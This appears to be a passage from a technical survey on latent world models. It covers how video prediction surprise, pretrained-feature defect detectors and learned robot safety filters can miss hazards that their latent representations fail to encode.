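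The rate of disagreement may not be typical, because at this stage the model got only 66 of the 150 pairs right by the usual method, and many of its answers were probably noise. By the end of training, the two methods agreed on about 89 percent of pairs, but accuracy was still close to 50 percent, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores were informative.

The method revealed more about the other models that Xu and Cai tested. In tests of whether objects move along a continuous path, a V-JEPA model that Su and colleagues had trained on children's head-camera footage scored about 80 percent under the usual scoring. Its accuracy fell to 54 percent when only the marked regions counted, so much of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. The original large V-JEPA rose from about 68 to 73 percent, which suggests that its score did respond to the violation.

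In one pair of videos from IntPhys, three of four models had a lower error for the impossible video than for the possible one exactly where the violation was. Xu and Cai suggest that this happened because the possible video contained a moving object there and the impossible one did not, but they have not tested this explanation. It would fit the results with the falling ball, in which the kind of motion mattered more than whether the motion was physically possible. It would also mean a problem for a robot that has to notice missing things. If a part disappears from a conveyor belt, the empty belt may be easier to predict than the moving part was, and the score could fall.

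### What the latent holds, what the predictor uses and what the score reveals

Saying that a world model "understands" a fact can mean that its latent holds the information, that its predictor uses it, or that its surprise score reveals it. Each claim needs a different test, and a model can pass one test and fail another.

To test what information the latents hold, Hristov and colleagues trained linear probes on latents of the large V-JEPA 2 model, using some scenes from IntPhys 2 for training and others for testing. The probes distinguished possible from impossible videos about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They identified which of four versions of a video was shown (original, hue-shifted, darkened or with a recoloured object) about 98 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Probes on the latents of VideoMAEv2, a pixel model, scored 49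 percent on physics and 95 percent on appearance. A linear probe can therefore read some information about physical possibility from V-JEPA 2's latents that it can't read from VideoMAEv2's, but much less than it can read about colour and brightness.

Other tests are more favourable to such latents. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared four video encoders on clips of people handling objects. V-JEPA models were better than VideoMAEv2 at recognizing pretended actions, such as a hand that seems to pick something up but never touches it. They were also more robust to damaged input. After the researchers removed many patches from the videos, a classifier could still identify the action, out of 174 possibilities, from V-JEPA 2.1's latents in 46.1 percent of clips. It could do so in only 2.7 percent of clips with a competing encoder,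 VideoPrism, even though VideoPrism's latents kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 with those of the undamaged clips. A small distance between two latents therefore doesn't prove that little information has been lost.

Researchers can test whether a predictor uses a piece of information by changing only that information and seeing whether the forecast gets worse. Hristov and colleagues kept the observed outcome fixed and gave the predictor the reverse of the action that had caused it. The error rose in LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, so all three predictors use the action. Alrasheed and colleagues provide indirect evidence of the same kind. They attached identical predictors and planners to different frozen encoders, and only the V-JEPA encoders led to near-complete success in a simulated manipulation task.

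Neither result shows that a high score indicates a wrong action or an impossible event, because other changes can raise the score more. In DINO-WM, a hue change raised the average error by 0.050, while a reversed action that altered the pixels by a similar amount raised it by 0.003. In JEPA-WM, the increases were 0.017 and 0.003. An operator who saw either model's score jump could not tell from the size of the jump whether the robot had moved the wrong way or the lighting had changed colour.

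The latents of V-JEPA 2 show a similar imbalance, although it shrinks in deeper layers. Hristov and colleagues measured how far a change moves the latent, as a percentage of the typical distance between the latents of two unrelated videos. In the first layer they examined, a hue shift moved the latent by 57 percent, and the difference between a possible and an impossible video moved it by 0.7 percent. In the last layer, the figures were 8 and 2 percent. The network suppresses colour and amplifies physical differences, but colour still has about four times the effect. This may be partly because a hue shift affects the whole picture, while a physical violation affects only a small part of it.

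Even these distances help little in predicting the surprise score. Hristov and colleagues tried to predict how much the error would differ between the impossible and possible versions of the falling-ball clips. A simple statistical model that used only the type of scene and basic visual measurements explained about 77 percent of the variation. Adding the distances between latents left that figure almost unchanged. So an engineer who has probed the encoder still has to test the surprise score itself.

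A predictor that uses information well can make a dangerous event less surprising. Suppose a lamp turns amber one second before a crane swings across the aisle, and the predictor has learned this connection. When the crane moves, the latent contains the hazard, but the score stays low and raises no alarm because the predictor forecast that latent correctly.

### Surprise as a ranking of driving scenes

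In *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture*, Jaiswal (2026) tested whether latent surprise can pick out difficult driving scenes from a large collection. The data were 1,322 five-second scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded urban driving. The model received the position, speed, direction and type of the car and up to 20 other road users, rather than camera images. It used the first half of each scene to predict the latent of the second half.

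Jaiswal ranked the scenes by surprise and counted how many of the top-ranked ones were complex, meaning they included events such as unprotected turns or nearby pedestrians. Of all the scenes, 43.6 percent were complex. Jaiswal used a copy of the network with random weights as a comparison.

| Share of scenes, from the top of the ranking | Complex scenes, trained model | Complex scenes, random weights |
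|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56.1% | 65.2% |
| 10% | 57.6% | 55.3% |
| 20% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| 30% | 52.8% | 47.7% |

The untrained network did better in the top 5 percent of the ranking. This group contains only 66 scenes and the difference is six scenes, so it may well be due to chance, as Jaiswal suggests. But an alarm with a high threshold responds only to scenes at the top of the ranking, and the study gives no evidence that training helped there.

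Across all possible cut-offs, the trained model ranked scenes better than the untrained network. Its average precision, which summarizes these results, was 0.512, compared with 0.489 for the untrained network and 0.436 for chance. The untrained network therefore achieved about 70 percent of the trained model's advantage over chance. An untrained network can still respond to simple properties of a scene, such as how much the road users move. Garrido and colleagues also compared V-JEPA with untrained networks, after finding that such networks could exploit accidental differences between some videos. The driving results include the scenes on which the model was trained, so they may not carry over to new recordings.

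Average surprise can be a poor guide to how dangerous a type of scene is. Stopping at a traffic light with no car ahead had the highest average, at 2.01. Scenes near a pedestrian on a crosswalk also scored high, at 1.83. But scenes near several pedestrians averaged 1.52, the second-lowest of 58 types and about the same as standing still in traffic. The pedestrians may have moved just as the model predicted, or the encoder may have dropped them from the latent. Either would produce a low score, so the score alone is not enough to tell which happened.

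## Which anomalies do detectors built on pretrained features miss?

A low surprise score near pedestrians may reflect a good forecast rather than detail the encoder discarded. Detectors that inspect still images avoid this ambiguity because they compare each image with normal images instead of with a forecast. People have also marked the defects in the test images, so researchers can count the ones a detector misses.

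The best-known benchmark, MVTec AD, covers 15 kinds of factory objects and textures, such as cables, screws and leather. Detectors train on 3,629 normal images and must then find the 1,258 defective ones among 1,725 test images. Many detectors use a frozen DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on a large collection of general photographs. The world model DINO-WM uses the same encoder, so its surprise score may miss the same defects that these detectors miss.

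### Scoring an image patch by patch

The encoder produces one latent for each image patch. A 672 by 672 pixel image has 48 by 48 patches, each 14 pixels on a side, and the largest DINOv2 model represents each patch with 1,536 numbers. The detector scores each patch and combines the highest scores into one score for the image.

The simplest patch score is the distance to the most similar patch in a stored collection of normal ones. Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026), in *SubspaceAD*, replace the collection with a subspace, the set of directions in which normal patches vary. They find these directions with principal component analysis and keep enough of them to account for 99 percent of the variance. The score is the squared length of whatever the subspace can't explain:

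s(x) = ‖ (x − μ) − C Cᵀ (x − μ) ‖²

where x is the patch's latent, μ is the average normal latent, and the columns of C are the directions kept. For example, suppose latents have two numbers, and normal patches vary in the first while the second is always 0.3. A patch at (0.8, 0.9) scores 0.6², or 0.36. A patch at (50, 0.3) scores zero, even if no normal patch ever had a first number above 2. The encoder has recorded that difference, but the score ignores it.

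A third kind of detector trains a small network to reproduce the latents of normal images and uses the network's error as the anomaly score. If the network trains on many kinds of objects, it may reproduce the latents of defects as well, and the error disappears. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, counter this by randomly switching off parts of the network during training and by loosening what it has to match, among other measures. With the same frozen encoder, their changes cut the detector's ranking errors on MVTec AD by about four fifths, so the encoder does not cause every miss.

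### Results near the ceiling, and below it

Researchers usually report the image-level AUROC, which is the probability that a random defective image scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50 percent. SubspaceAD reaches 99.2 percent on MVTec AD when it learns from all the normal images, and 97.1 percent when it learns from a single normal image of each object. Dinomaly2 reaches 99.9 percent, but its results vary widely across benchmarks:

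| Images | Dinomaly2, image-level AUROC |
|---|---|
| Factory objects and textures (MVTec AD) | 99.9% |
| Circuit boards, food and other products (VisA) | 99.3% |
| Factory parts, some with tiny defects (Real-IAD) | 92.1% |
| Scans of brains, livers and retinas (Uni-Medical) | 86.7% |
| Drone footage of roads and other scenes (Drone-Anomaly) | 84.8% |
| Outdoor equipment (MIAD) | 84.5% |
| Dying cells in worm embryos (ApoCell) | 83.2% |

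If the scores of healthy and diseased scans follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 86.7 percent catches about 47 percent of the diseased scans at a 5 percent false alarm rate. With an AUROC of 99.9 percent, a detector catches nearly all defects at the same false alarm rate. Dinomaly2 still beat the other detectors that Guo and colleagues compared on the medical, drone and outdoor images, so its lower AUROCs there are due more to hard images than to a weak detector.

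### Small defects and averages

A small defect changes few patches. In *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors*, Zhai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pasted artificial defects of increasing size onto a normal image and measured how far the image's latents moved. With both the DINOv2 and SigLIP encoders, the distance grew with the area of the defect.

Higher resolution spreads a defect over more patches, but it did not improve image-level detection on MVTec AD. When Guo and colleagues enlarged the input from 280 to 448 pixels a side, raising the number of patches from 400 to 1,024, the image-level AUROC stayed at 99.8 percent. The detector did outline defects more accurately, with pixel-level average precision rising from 66.7 to 70.3 percent. Most defects in this benchmark are evidently large enough to register at the lower resolution, so the test is weak evidence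 about tiny ones. Some older detectors got worse with larger images. RD4AD, for example, fell from 94.6 to 91.9 percent between 256 and 384 pixels.

A detector can also miss a small anomaly because of how it combines patch scores. Suppose an image has 256 patches, each with an error of 1, and a crack raises one of them to 10. The maximum error rises tenfold, but the mean rises by only 3.5 percent. If the mean varies by 5 percent between normal images, a detector that uses it will probably miss the crack. Averaging was also a problem in Xu and Cai's video tests, where error in the background could outweigh error at the violation.

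If a detector uses only the highest patch score, one noisy patch can set off the alarm. Zhai and colleagues compared averages over different numbers of top-scoring patches, out of about a thousand per image. On MVTec AD, the AUROC was 94.8 percent with only the highest patch, 96.1 percent with the top ten and 95.7 percent with the top twenty. Dinomaly2 and SubspaceAD average the top 1 percent of the scores. For Real-IAD, Guo and colleagues lowered this to 0.1 percent because the dataset's defects are so small. Engineers can make that choice only if they know roughly how large the defects will be.

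### When every piece looks normal

Some defects, called logical anomalies, consist of normal pieces in the wrong arrangement. *Flownomaly* (Perrone Ribeiro, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) gives the example of a cable whose coloured wires are in the wrong positions. Its detector adds noise to each patch's latent, uses a trained network to recover a normal version, and scores how much that version differs from the original. Each wire looks like a normal wire, so the network changes little and the anomaly map is empty. The map is also empty for a circuit board with a missing component, because the exposed board looks like bare board elsewhere in the normal images.

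SubspaceAD has similar trouble with swapped cables and a missing transistor. Across all transistor images, though, it ranks defective ones above normal ones 96.6 percent of the time after learning from one normal image. It is much worse at locating the defects, scoring 68.9 percent for overlap with the true defect regions on transistors, compared with an average of 94.5 percent for all objects. The detector can still respond to many logical anomalies because they change how some patch looks, for instance when a misplaced part leaves an odd edge.

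A detector can also miss a defect because its training images present that defect as normal. Lendering and colleagues usually add 30 rotated copies of each normal image, because many factory parts can lie at any angle. They leave transistors out, since MVTec AD counts a rotated transistor as defective. When they included rotated transistors as a test, the AUROC fell from 96.6 to 89.1 percent. The encoder was frozen throughout, so the drop came from treating rotated transistors as normal. Rotated copies still help on average, as Flownomaly's mean AUROC on MVTec AD drops from 97.8 to 93.8 percent without them.

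Context can help with some of these errors. Guo and colleagues note that a car is normal on a highway but not on a footpath, although its patches look the same in both places. Dinomaly2 therefore subtracts a latent that describes the whole image from the latent of each patch. Adding only this step to a basic version of the detector raised the AUROC on VisA from 96.2 to 97.4 percent. The step separates types of scene but does not check the order of wires within a cable. Some other detectors add an autoencoder to check the overall arrangement.

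### Poor light and missing sensors

Zhai and colleagues report a missed defect on a candle photographed at a different exposure, in an image where the defect almost blended into the background. Such a miss can occur because the camera barely captures the defect, as with a clear film of oil under dim lamps.

Another sensor can supply information that the image lacks. On MVTec 3D-AD, a benchmark of scanned objects, Dinomaly2 scored 95.0 percent with colour images alone and 97.4 percent after Guo and colleagues added depth measurements, which cut the share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order by nearly half. They ran the depth map through the same frozen encoder and averaged the two sets of latents, so the gain came from the new measurements rather than a more elaborate model.

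MVTec AD contains few difficult lighting conditions, so Heckler-Kram and colleagues (2025) built a successor, described in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, lighting from behind or from the side, and extremely small defects. In their tests at its release, the leading detectors averaged below 60 percent on a measure of how well they outline defects. Newer detectors may do better, but the result shows how much a score above 99 percent can depend on clear pictures of opaque objects.

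### Rare in pretraining, rare in use

"Rare" can refer to the photographs used to train the encoder or to the images the detector processes in use. The medical results may reflect rarity in pretraining, since an encoder trained mostly on everyday photographs may lack features for the signs of disease in a brain scan. Dinomaly2 was trained on 13,339 normal scans, nearly four times as many normal images as in MVTec AD, and still scored only 86.7 percent. But diseased tissue can also be hard for any observer to tell from healthy tissue, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

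A normal pattern that is rare in use causes a different problem, which *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (Pröll and Hegenbart, 2026) explains for SubspaceAD. The pattern adds little variance, so the subspace may leave it out. Suppose one normal patch in a thousand shows a blob of solder that shifts the latent by 2 in a direction no other patch uses. The blob adds about 0.004 to the variance. If the total variance is 1, that is 0.4 percent, and the direction may fall within the 1 percent that SubspaceAD discards. Every normal blob then scores about 4 and can cause a false alarm. Keeping the direction stops these false alarms, but a blob on a part that should have no solder then also scores zero.

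Pröll and Hegenbart reduce this conflict by sorting normal patches into up to 128 groups of similar appearance and fitting a separate subspace to each. A single subspace needs about 940 directions to explain 99 percent of the variance, while the median group needs about 312. With fewer directions in each subspace, a defect is more likely to affect the score. The AUROC on VisA's circuit boards rose by 2.8 points on average, although it fell by 0.7 points for pictures of single objects, which vary less. The method doesn't solve the problem of swapped wires, because it accepts a patch that fits any of the subspaces, wherever the patch lies in the image.

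An anomaly's rarity can also help the detector. Lendering and colleagues fitted SubspaceAD to the unlabelled test images themselves, defects included. Almost three quarters of the MVTec AD test images are defective, but most patches in them are normal, and the defects have little in common. The subspace therefore captured the normal patches, and the AUROC was still 96.6 percent. A few unnoticed hazards in a robot's recordings of normal operation need not ruin a score of this kind. A hazard that appears often and always looks the same is more dangerous, because the subspace can include a direction that represents it.

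### The familiarity hypothesis

*The familiarity hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) argues that such detectors notice the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. The paper studied image classifiers that have to recognize when a picture shows a category they never learned. The best methods treated a weak response to every known category as a sign of novelty. If a picture shows a dog next to an unknown machine, the dog produces a strong response and these methods miss the machine.

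Patch detectors avoid part of this problem. The machine has its own patches, and the dog's patches can't lower the overall score if the detector uses only the highest patch scores. A distance or a residual can also rise because a feature has become stronger, whereas the classifier's score falls only when familiar features weaken. But only features that the encoder has can become stronger.

The defects that Zhai and colleagues pasted in also covered whatever was underneath, so the latent could have moved because familiar features disappeared rather than because the encoder registered something new. A cleaner test would add something new without hiding anything, such as a transparent film over a surface.

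Flownomaly failed to detect the missing component on the circuit board because the gap showed bare board, which is also familiar. This complicates the hypothesis, under which a detector should be good at noticing that something familiar has gone. A patch detector notices a missing object only if the patches that replace it look unusual.

### Do better encoders solve the problem?

Better encoders might eliminate many of these misses. Guo and colleagues compared encoders on MVTec AD and found that an encoder's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs explained 91 percent of the variation in how well it detected anomalies. The encoder matters even more when a detector learns from a single normal image per object. In that setting, Zhai and colleagues measured an AUROC of 73.1 percent with an older convolutional network, 79.0 percent with CLIP, which learned from images and captions, and 96.1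 percent with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Perrone Ribeiro and colleagues also raised the AUROC on VisA from 91.8 to 95.3 percent by replacing the smallest DINOv2 model with the largest.

The trend weakens among the largest models. Both Flownomaly and SubspaceAD did no better with a DINOv3 model of 7 billion parameters than with a DINOv2 model of about 1.1 billion. Pröll and Hegenbart found that DINOv2 was better at deciding whether an image had a defect and DINOv3 at marking its location. The map for the swapped wires was empty even with the largest DINOv2 model. A detector that never compares one wire with another can miss the swap even if the encoder represents each wire perfectly.

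ImageNet accuracy also poorly predicts how well a detector finds the defective pixels. MAE, an encoder trained by reconstruction, had the lowest ImageNet accuracy in the comparison by Guo and colleagues, 68.0 percent, against 84.8 percent for a version of DINOv2. On 224-by-224-pixel images, both reached a pixel-level precision of 63.0 percent, although the image-level AUROC was 97.3 percent with MAE and 99.3 percent with DINOv2. Training an encoder to reproduce pixels may therefore preserve the detail that locates a defect and still make defective images harder to tell from normal ones.

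The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of encoder, because a detector that reads the wrong layer can miss a defect that the encoder has represented in another. An encoder processes an image in dozens of successive layers, and SubspaceAD averages the latents from seven middle ones. When Lendering and colleagues used only the last layer, the AUROC on VisA fell from 94.1 to 89.3 percent. They attribute the drop to the deepest layers, which tend to replace local detail with information about the type of object. Very early layers are even worse. Flownomaly dropped from 95.3 to 86.0 percent on VisA when it used layers from the first part of the network.

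### From still images to world models

Zhai and colleagues based their detector on JEPA's idea of predicting in latent space. They trained a network to turn the latents of an image with pasted defects into those of the original. The anomaly score is the distance between the predicted normal latent and the observed one. Latent surprise makes the same comparison, except that its prediction comes from earlier frames and the agent's actions.

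A world model has an advantage in detecting missing parts because it uses earlier frames. If a component was on the board a moment ago, the forecast should include it, so the bare board won't match the forecast. As with the lamp that turns red, this works only if the camera recorded the scene before the change.

The lesson about averages applies directly to world models that keep a latent for each patch, such as DINO-WM and V-JEPA, because engineers can score the patches with the highest prediction error separately. LeWorldModel has one latent for the whole frame, so a small hazard has to change that latent to be detected.

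A robot also needs a threshold that works in every room it enters. Inspection benchmarks usually evaluate each type of object separately, so they don't show whether a normal circuit board gets a higher anomaly score than a broken bottle. When Guo and colleagues pooled all objects in MVTec AD, the AUROC of an older detector, ReContrast, fell from 98.3 to 90.7 percent. A mid-sized Dinomaly2 fell only from 99.8 to 98.9 percent, so good design can avoid most of this loss.

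The drone and outdoor results are probably a better guide to detection on a moving robot than those from MVTec AD, where the camera is fixed and the object fills the picture. Even the drone and outdoor results may overstate how well detection would work in a world model that trains its own encoder. DINOv2 was trained on a vast range of photographs, while an encoder trained on a few hours of warehouse recordings learns from far less, and its training also favours dropping details it can't predict.

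## What happens when a robot's safety controller reads a latent state that lacks the hazard?

A latent safety filter can overrule a robot's main controller. For each action the controller proposes, the filter uses the world model to forecast the next latent from the current one. If the forecast is too dangerous, the filter substitutes a backup action, such as braking. Latent surprise instead measures how far a forecast was from the observed latent. Both are computed from the same latents, so both can miss a hazard that the latents don't encode.

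Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter for failures that are hard to describe in equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The method starts with a classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled examples, that gives a negative number when the latent z shows a failure. A second function, V(z), estimates the lowest ℓ the robot will reach from z if it does everything it can to stay safe:

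V(z) = min { ℓ(z), highest V(next z) that any action can achieve }

For example, suppose ℓ is the distance in metres to the edge of a loading dock, and a robot is rolling towards it from 1 m away. If the hardest possible braking stops the robot 0.2 m short, V is 0.2. If the robot would still overshoot by 0.1 m, V is −0.1 and no action can stop it in time. The filter switches to the backup action when V for the forecast latent falls to a small positive threshold.

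Both V and the backup action are learned from sequences that the world model generates. A fact missing from the latent can therefore cause the filter to intervene at the wrong time or with an action that does not remove the danger.

### A pan of wax on a hot plate

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) observed the second kind of damage in an experiment reported in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hot plate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. An ordinary camera can show that wax has melted but not how hot it is. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that current observations do not reveal a quantity that determines whether the robot is safe.

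The experiment compared three filters in 20 trials each. The last column gives the brightness of the wax (brighter means hotter) in an infrared image when the filter intervened.

| Input to the encoder | Images the model learned to reconstruct | Trials with a lift | Brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Camera | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Camera and infrared | Camera and infrared | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
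| Camera | Camera and infrared | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The camera-only filter did intervene, but in 17 of 20 trials its backup action left the pan on the hot plate. With only 20 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its lift rate is wide, from 4 to 39 percent. The interval for the other two filters starts at 80 percent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

In a simulation by the same researchers, training produced such a useless backup. A vehicle starts on a hot disc and heats up until it leaves, but in the camera images it looks burnt only after it has left. The filter trained on these images learned to stop the vehicle on the disc, where the heat kept rising but no image showed a failure. With infrared images added, the filter learned to accelerate off the disc. Latent surprise probably would not have helped the camera-only vehicle, because a stationary vehicle in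 an unchanging picture is easy to predict.

### How much the images reveal

Kim and colleagues propose a test that engineers can run before building a filter. It estimates what fraction of the uncertainty about the safety label Y disappears once the observation X is known:

I(Y; X) / H(Y)

The ratio is 0 if the observation carries no information about safety and 1 if the observation fully determines it. For the wax, it was 0.221 with camera images and 0.801 with infrared images. These values are lower bounds, so a low one can also mean that the estimation method missed information in the observation.

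The ratio can reveal a problem that ordinary accuracy hides. In the vehicle simulation, safety labels based on camera images were correct 86.4 percent of the time, but the ratio was only 0.182, compared with 0.909 for infrared images. When most states are safe, a classifier can score well by labeling nearly all of them safe. Weighting safe and unsafe states equally lowered the camera accuracy to 73.8 percent.

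*Latent Safety Filters* points out that the ratio does not reflect how the missing quantity changes over time. The ratio could be the same for a hidden temperature that falls back on its own and for one that keeps climbing.

### Infrared during training only

The third filter in the table is the remedy Kim and colleagues propose for estimation gaps. During training, the model must reconstruct infrared images as well as camera images, but its encoder receives only camera images, so the robot needs no infrared camera when it operates.

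This training improved the model's forecasts of outcomes but did not make the temperature readable. The resulting latent had an information ratio of 0.15, about the same as the camera-only model's, as expected with the same input images. Over 16 steps, however, the model's predictions of safe and unsafe outcomes reached an F1 score of 0.943, where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.986 of the model that received infrared images as input. The researchers could not determine whether better latents or better forecasts from them made the difference. Either way, the filter had learned that lifting the pan is safer than leaving it, which is true at any temperature.

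However, the filter was unnecessarily cautious. On average, it lifted the pan earlier than the filter with infrared input, and at much more variable temperatures. It had learned an effective backup action but could not detect when the robot needed it.

### A bottle that may be empty

In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. A camera can show spilled rice on the table, but not whether the bottle contains any. This is a prediction gap, where the failure becomes visible only once it occurs. For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained a second model that also received readings from a touch sensor in the gripper.

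Here the filter ran each proposed sequence of movements through the world model and took the highest spill probability at any point in the sequence. If that probability reached a threshold, the arm stayed still. For many of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model predicted a lower spill probability than the model with touch did.

The problem was again hard to see in average accuracy. On a set of recorded movements, the camera-only model had an F1 score of 0.988 and the model with touch had 0.991. The reported rates imply that the two disagreed on only about 1 percent of the movements. The model with touch was right in three quarters of those cases.

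The researchers left the models unchanged and adjusted the threshold by conformal calibration. They used the method earlier to cap the rate of false alarms for the cable-plugging robot, but here it caps the rate of missed spills, which requires examples of spills. The arm tilted a full bottle until it had caused 50 spills, and the researchers recorded the spill probability the model assigned to each. They allowed a miss rate of 12 percent, which puts the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 values. If a new spill resembles the recorded ones, its probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is 6 in 51, or 11.8 percent.

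The threshold was 24 percent for the model with touch and 2 percent for the camera-only model, because the camera-only model had given many real spills very low probabilities. Each filter then ran in 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| Filter | Full bottle, pours allowed | Empty bottle, pours allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

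Both filters came close to the target for full bottles. But the camera-only filter treated full and empty bottles almost alike, so calibration made it safer by making it refuse most pours, including 82 percent of the harmless ones. The method also needs staged failures, which engineers can collect for spilled rice but not for a hazard nobody has anticipated.

### A block in plain view

Mootz and colleagues studied a hazard that the camera images show clearly, unlike the hazards of a warm pan or an opaque bottle. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block in one of its seven free cells. The encoder receives two successive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. An action consists of five pushes on the ball, and if the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. The researchers label an action hazardous if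 the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while it brakes afterwards.

The researchers compared filters built on three latents:

- **The planner's latent** has 192 numbers. Its encoder learned to predict the next latent and to infer the pushes on the ball, an objective that gives it little reason to record a block the pushes do not move.
- **The jointly trained latent** comes from the same model with one more training task, predicting the safety labels.
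- **The safety latent** has only 20 numbers. It comes from a separate encoder that learned from the safety labels alone.

To test whether each latent encoded the block's position, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball, goal and action, but the block stood in a different place, which made the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separated a pair if it refused the action in the hazardous scene and accepted it in the safe one. The filter on the planner's latent separated no pairs. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter on the jointly trained latent separated 10 percent of pairs, and the filter on the safety latent separated 86 percent.

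Distances between the latents explain these results. Moving the block shifted the planner's latent by about 0.001 percent of the typical distance between hazard scenes from different pairs, compared with about 1 percent for the jointly trained latent and 88 percent for the safety latent. The two scenes of a pair therefore lie almost exactly on one fiber of the planner's encoder, so any calculation on the latent must return nearly the same result for both. This includes the latent surprise score, which would hardly change if a block appeared in a new place.

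### How many safe actions a latent forces a filter to refuse

A filter that cannot distinguish a hazardous scene from a safe one can still avoid the hazard by blocking the action in both. Mootz and colleagues measure how many safe actions this would block. They sort recorded latents into 100 groups by similarity and actions into nine groups, and call each combination a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard.

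Suppose a cell holds 40 safe actions and one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject the hazard only by rejecting the 40 safe actions too. To accept no recorded hazard, it only has to reject the cells that contain one. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must reject. It was 96 to 97 percent for the planner's latent, 94 to 96 percent for the jointly trained latent and 44 to 46 percent for the safety latent.

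The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With 200 groups of latents instead of 100, it fell to between 84 and 86 percent for the planner's latent and to 37 percent for the safety latent. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any latent, even a useless one. So an overlap value means little unless it is compared with another latent's value under the same grouping.

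Trained filters can also do better than the overlap suggests because they can draw boundaries inside a cell and may accept a few hazards. Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier on each latent and used conformal calibration to limit the accepted hazards to 2 percent.

| Latent | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
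| Jointly trained latent | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Safety latent | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Some refusals come from the classifier rather than from missing information. Even when given the true positions of the ball and the block, the same classifier refused 25.9 percent of safe actions. The ranking of the three filters also depends on how strict they are. When the researchers allowed 20 percent of hazards through, all three refused about 4 percent of safe actions, so the safety latent no longer had an advantage.

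### Meeting the error bound and still missing the block

The filter on the planner's latent accepted no more than 2 percent of all hazards, as required, but it accepted 15.3 percent of those caused by the block. Most hazards involved the walls, which never move, so the ball's position and velocity are enough to recognize many of them.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 hazards involve walls and 100 involve the block. If the filter accepts 3 of the wall hazards and 15 of the block hazards, its acceptance rate averages 1.8 percent across all hazards. The guarantee holds, but 15 of the 18 accepted hazards involve the block, which the latent does not represent.

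The rice experiment avoided this because every calibration example was a spill. Engineers could likewise calibrate the maze filter on block hazards alone, but they would first have to know that the block was the problem. The latent is also nearly the same wherever the block stands, so a filter with a stricter threshold would catch more block hazards only by rejecting more safe actions too.

Calibration also assumes that future actions resemble the recorded ones, which in the maze were random. A planner heading for a goal proposes different actions, so Mootz and colleagues ran the planner with each filter. With no filter, the ball hit the block in 11 percent of 150 episodes and reached the goal in 72 percent of the 109 episodes where the goal was reachable. With the filter on the planner's latent, block collisions fell to 3 percent, but the ball reached only 39 percent of the goals. It got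 stuck in the other 61 percent, which would itself reduce collisions. The filter on the safety latent cut block collisions to 1 percent and still reached 72 percent of the goals, although it allowed more wall collisions, 6 percent against 1.

These numbers come from one simulated maze and one world model. The planner's latent and the jointly trained latent each came from a single training run, so the 10 percent figure for joint training might be somewhat different in another run.

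### Labels that reach the encoder

Safety labels did surprisingly little in joint training, even though the same labels alone produced an encoder that kept the block. Other work suggests that labels help more when the safety task can reshape the encoder freely. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared frozen and adjustable versions of five pretrained encoders in simulated driving, navigation and object handling. Adjusting the encoder while training the filter substantially improved collision avoidance. But the adjusted latents no longer fitted the world model, which had been trained on the old ones, so the filter could not use the world model's forecasts. A separate safety encoder avoids that conflict because the planner keeps its own latent, but it requires running a second network.

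Another option, which takes less compute, is to leave the encoder unchanged and train a small network on top of it. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) did this in *AnySafe* after finding that raw latents were often a poor guide to how closely a situation resembled a failure. Such a network can amplify a faint trace of a hazard, but it can't recover a trace that the encoder removed.

### Whether the sensor or the encoder is at fault

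In the wax task, the sensor misses the hazard, so the robot needs another sensor or more caution. In the maze, the encoder drops the block, but a different encoder kept it with about a tenth as many numbers. Another camera would not necessarily have helped, since an encoder trained in the same way could drop the block from the new images too.

Engineers could tell the two cases apart by computing Kim and colleagues' information ratio separately for the observations and the latents. If both ratios are low, the sensor probably failed to capture the hazard, as with the wax. If only the latents' ratio is low, the encoder probably discarded it. The test requires labelled examples of the hazard, and Kim and colleagues warn that finding out what a latent lacks is harder outside controlled settings like theirs, where they could decide exactly what each sensor revealed.

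### Making the filter respond to prediction error

A filter can also use latent surprise, the distance between the forecast and the observed latent, as an input. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure this distance at every step. Recent distances set the radius of a region around the next forecast, and the filter uses the lowest V in that region. For example, if V is 0.3 at the forecast but 0.1 elsewhere in the region, a filter with a threshold of 0.15 switches to the backup action. When the forecasts are accurate, the region is small and the filter rarely interferes.

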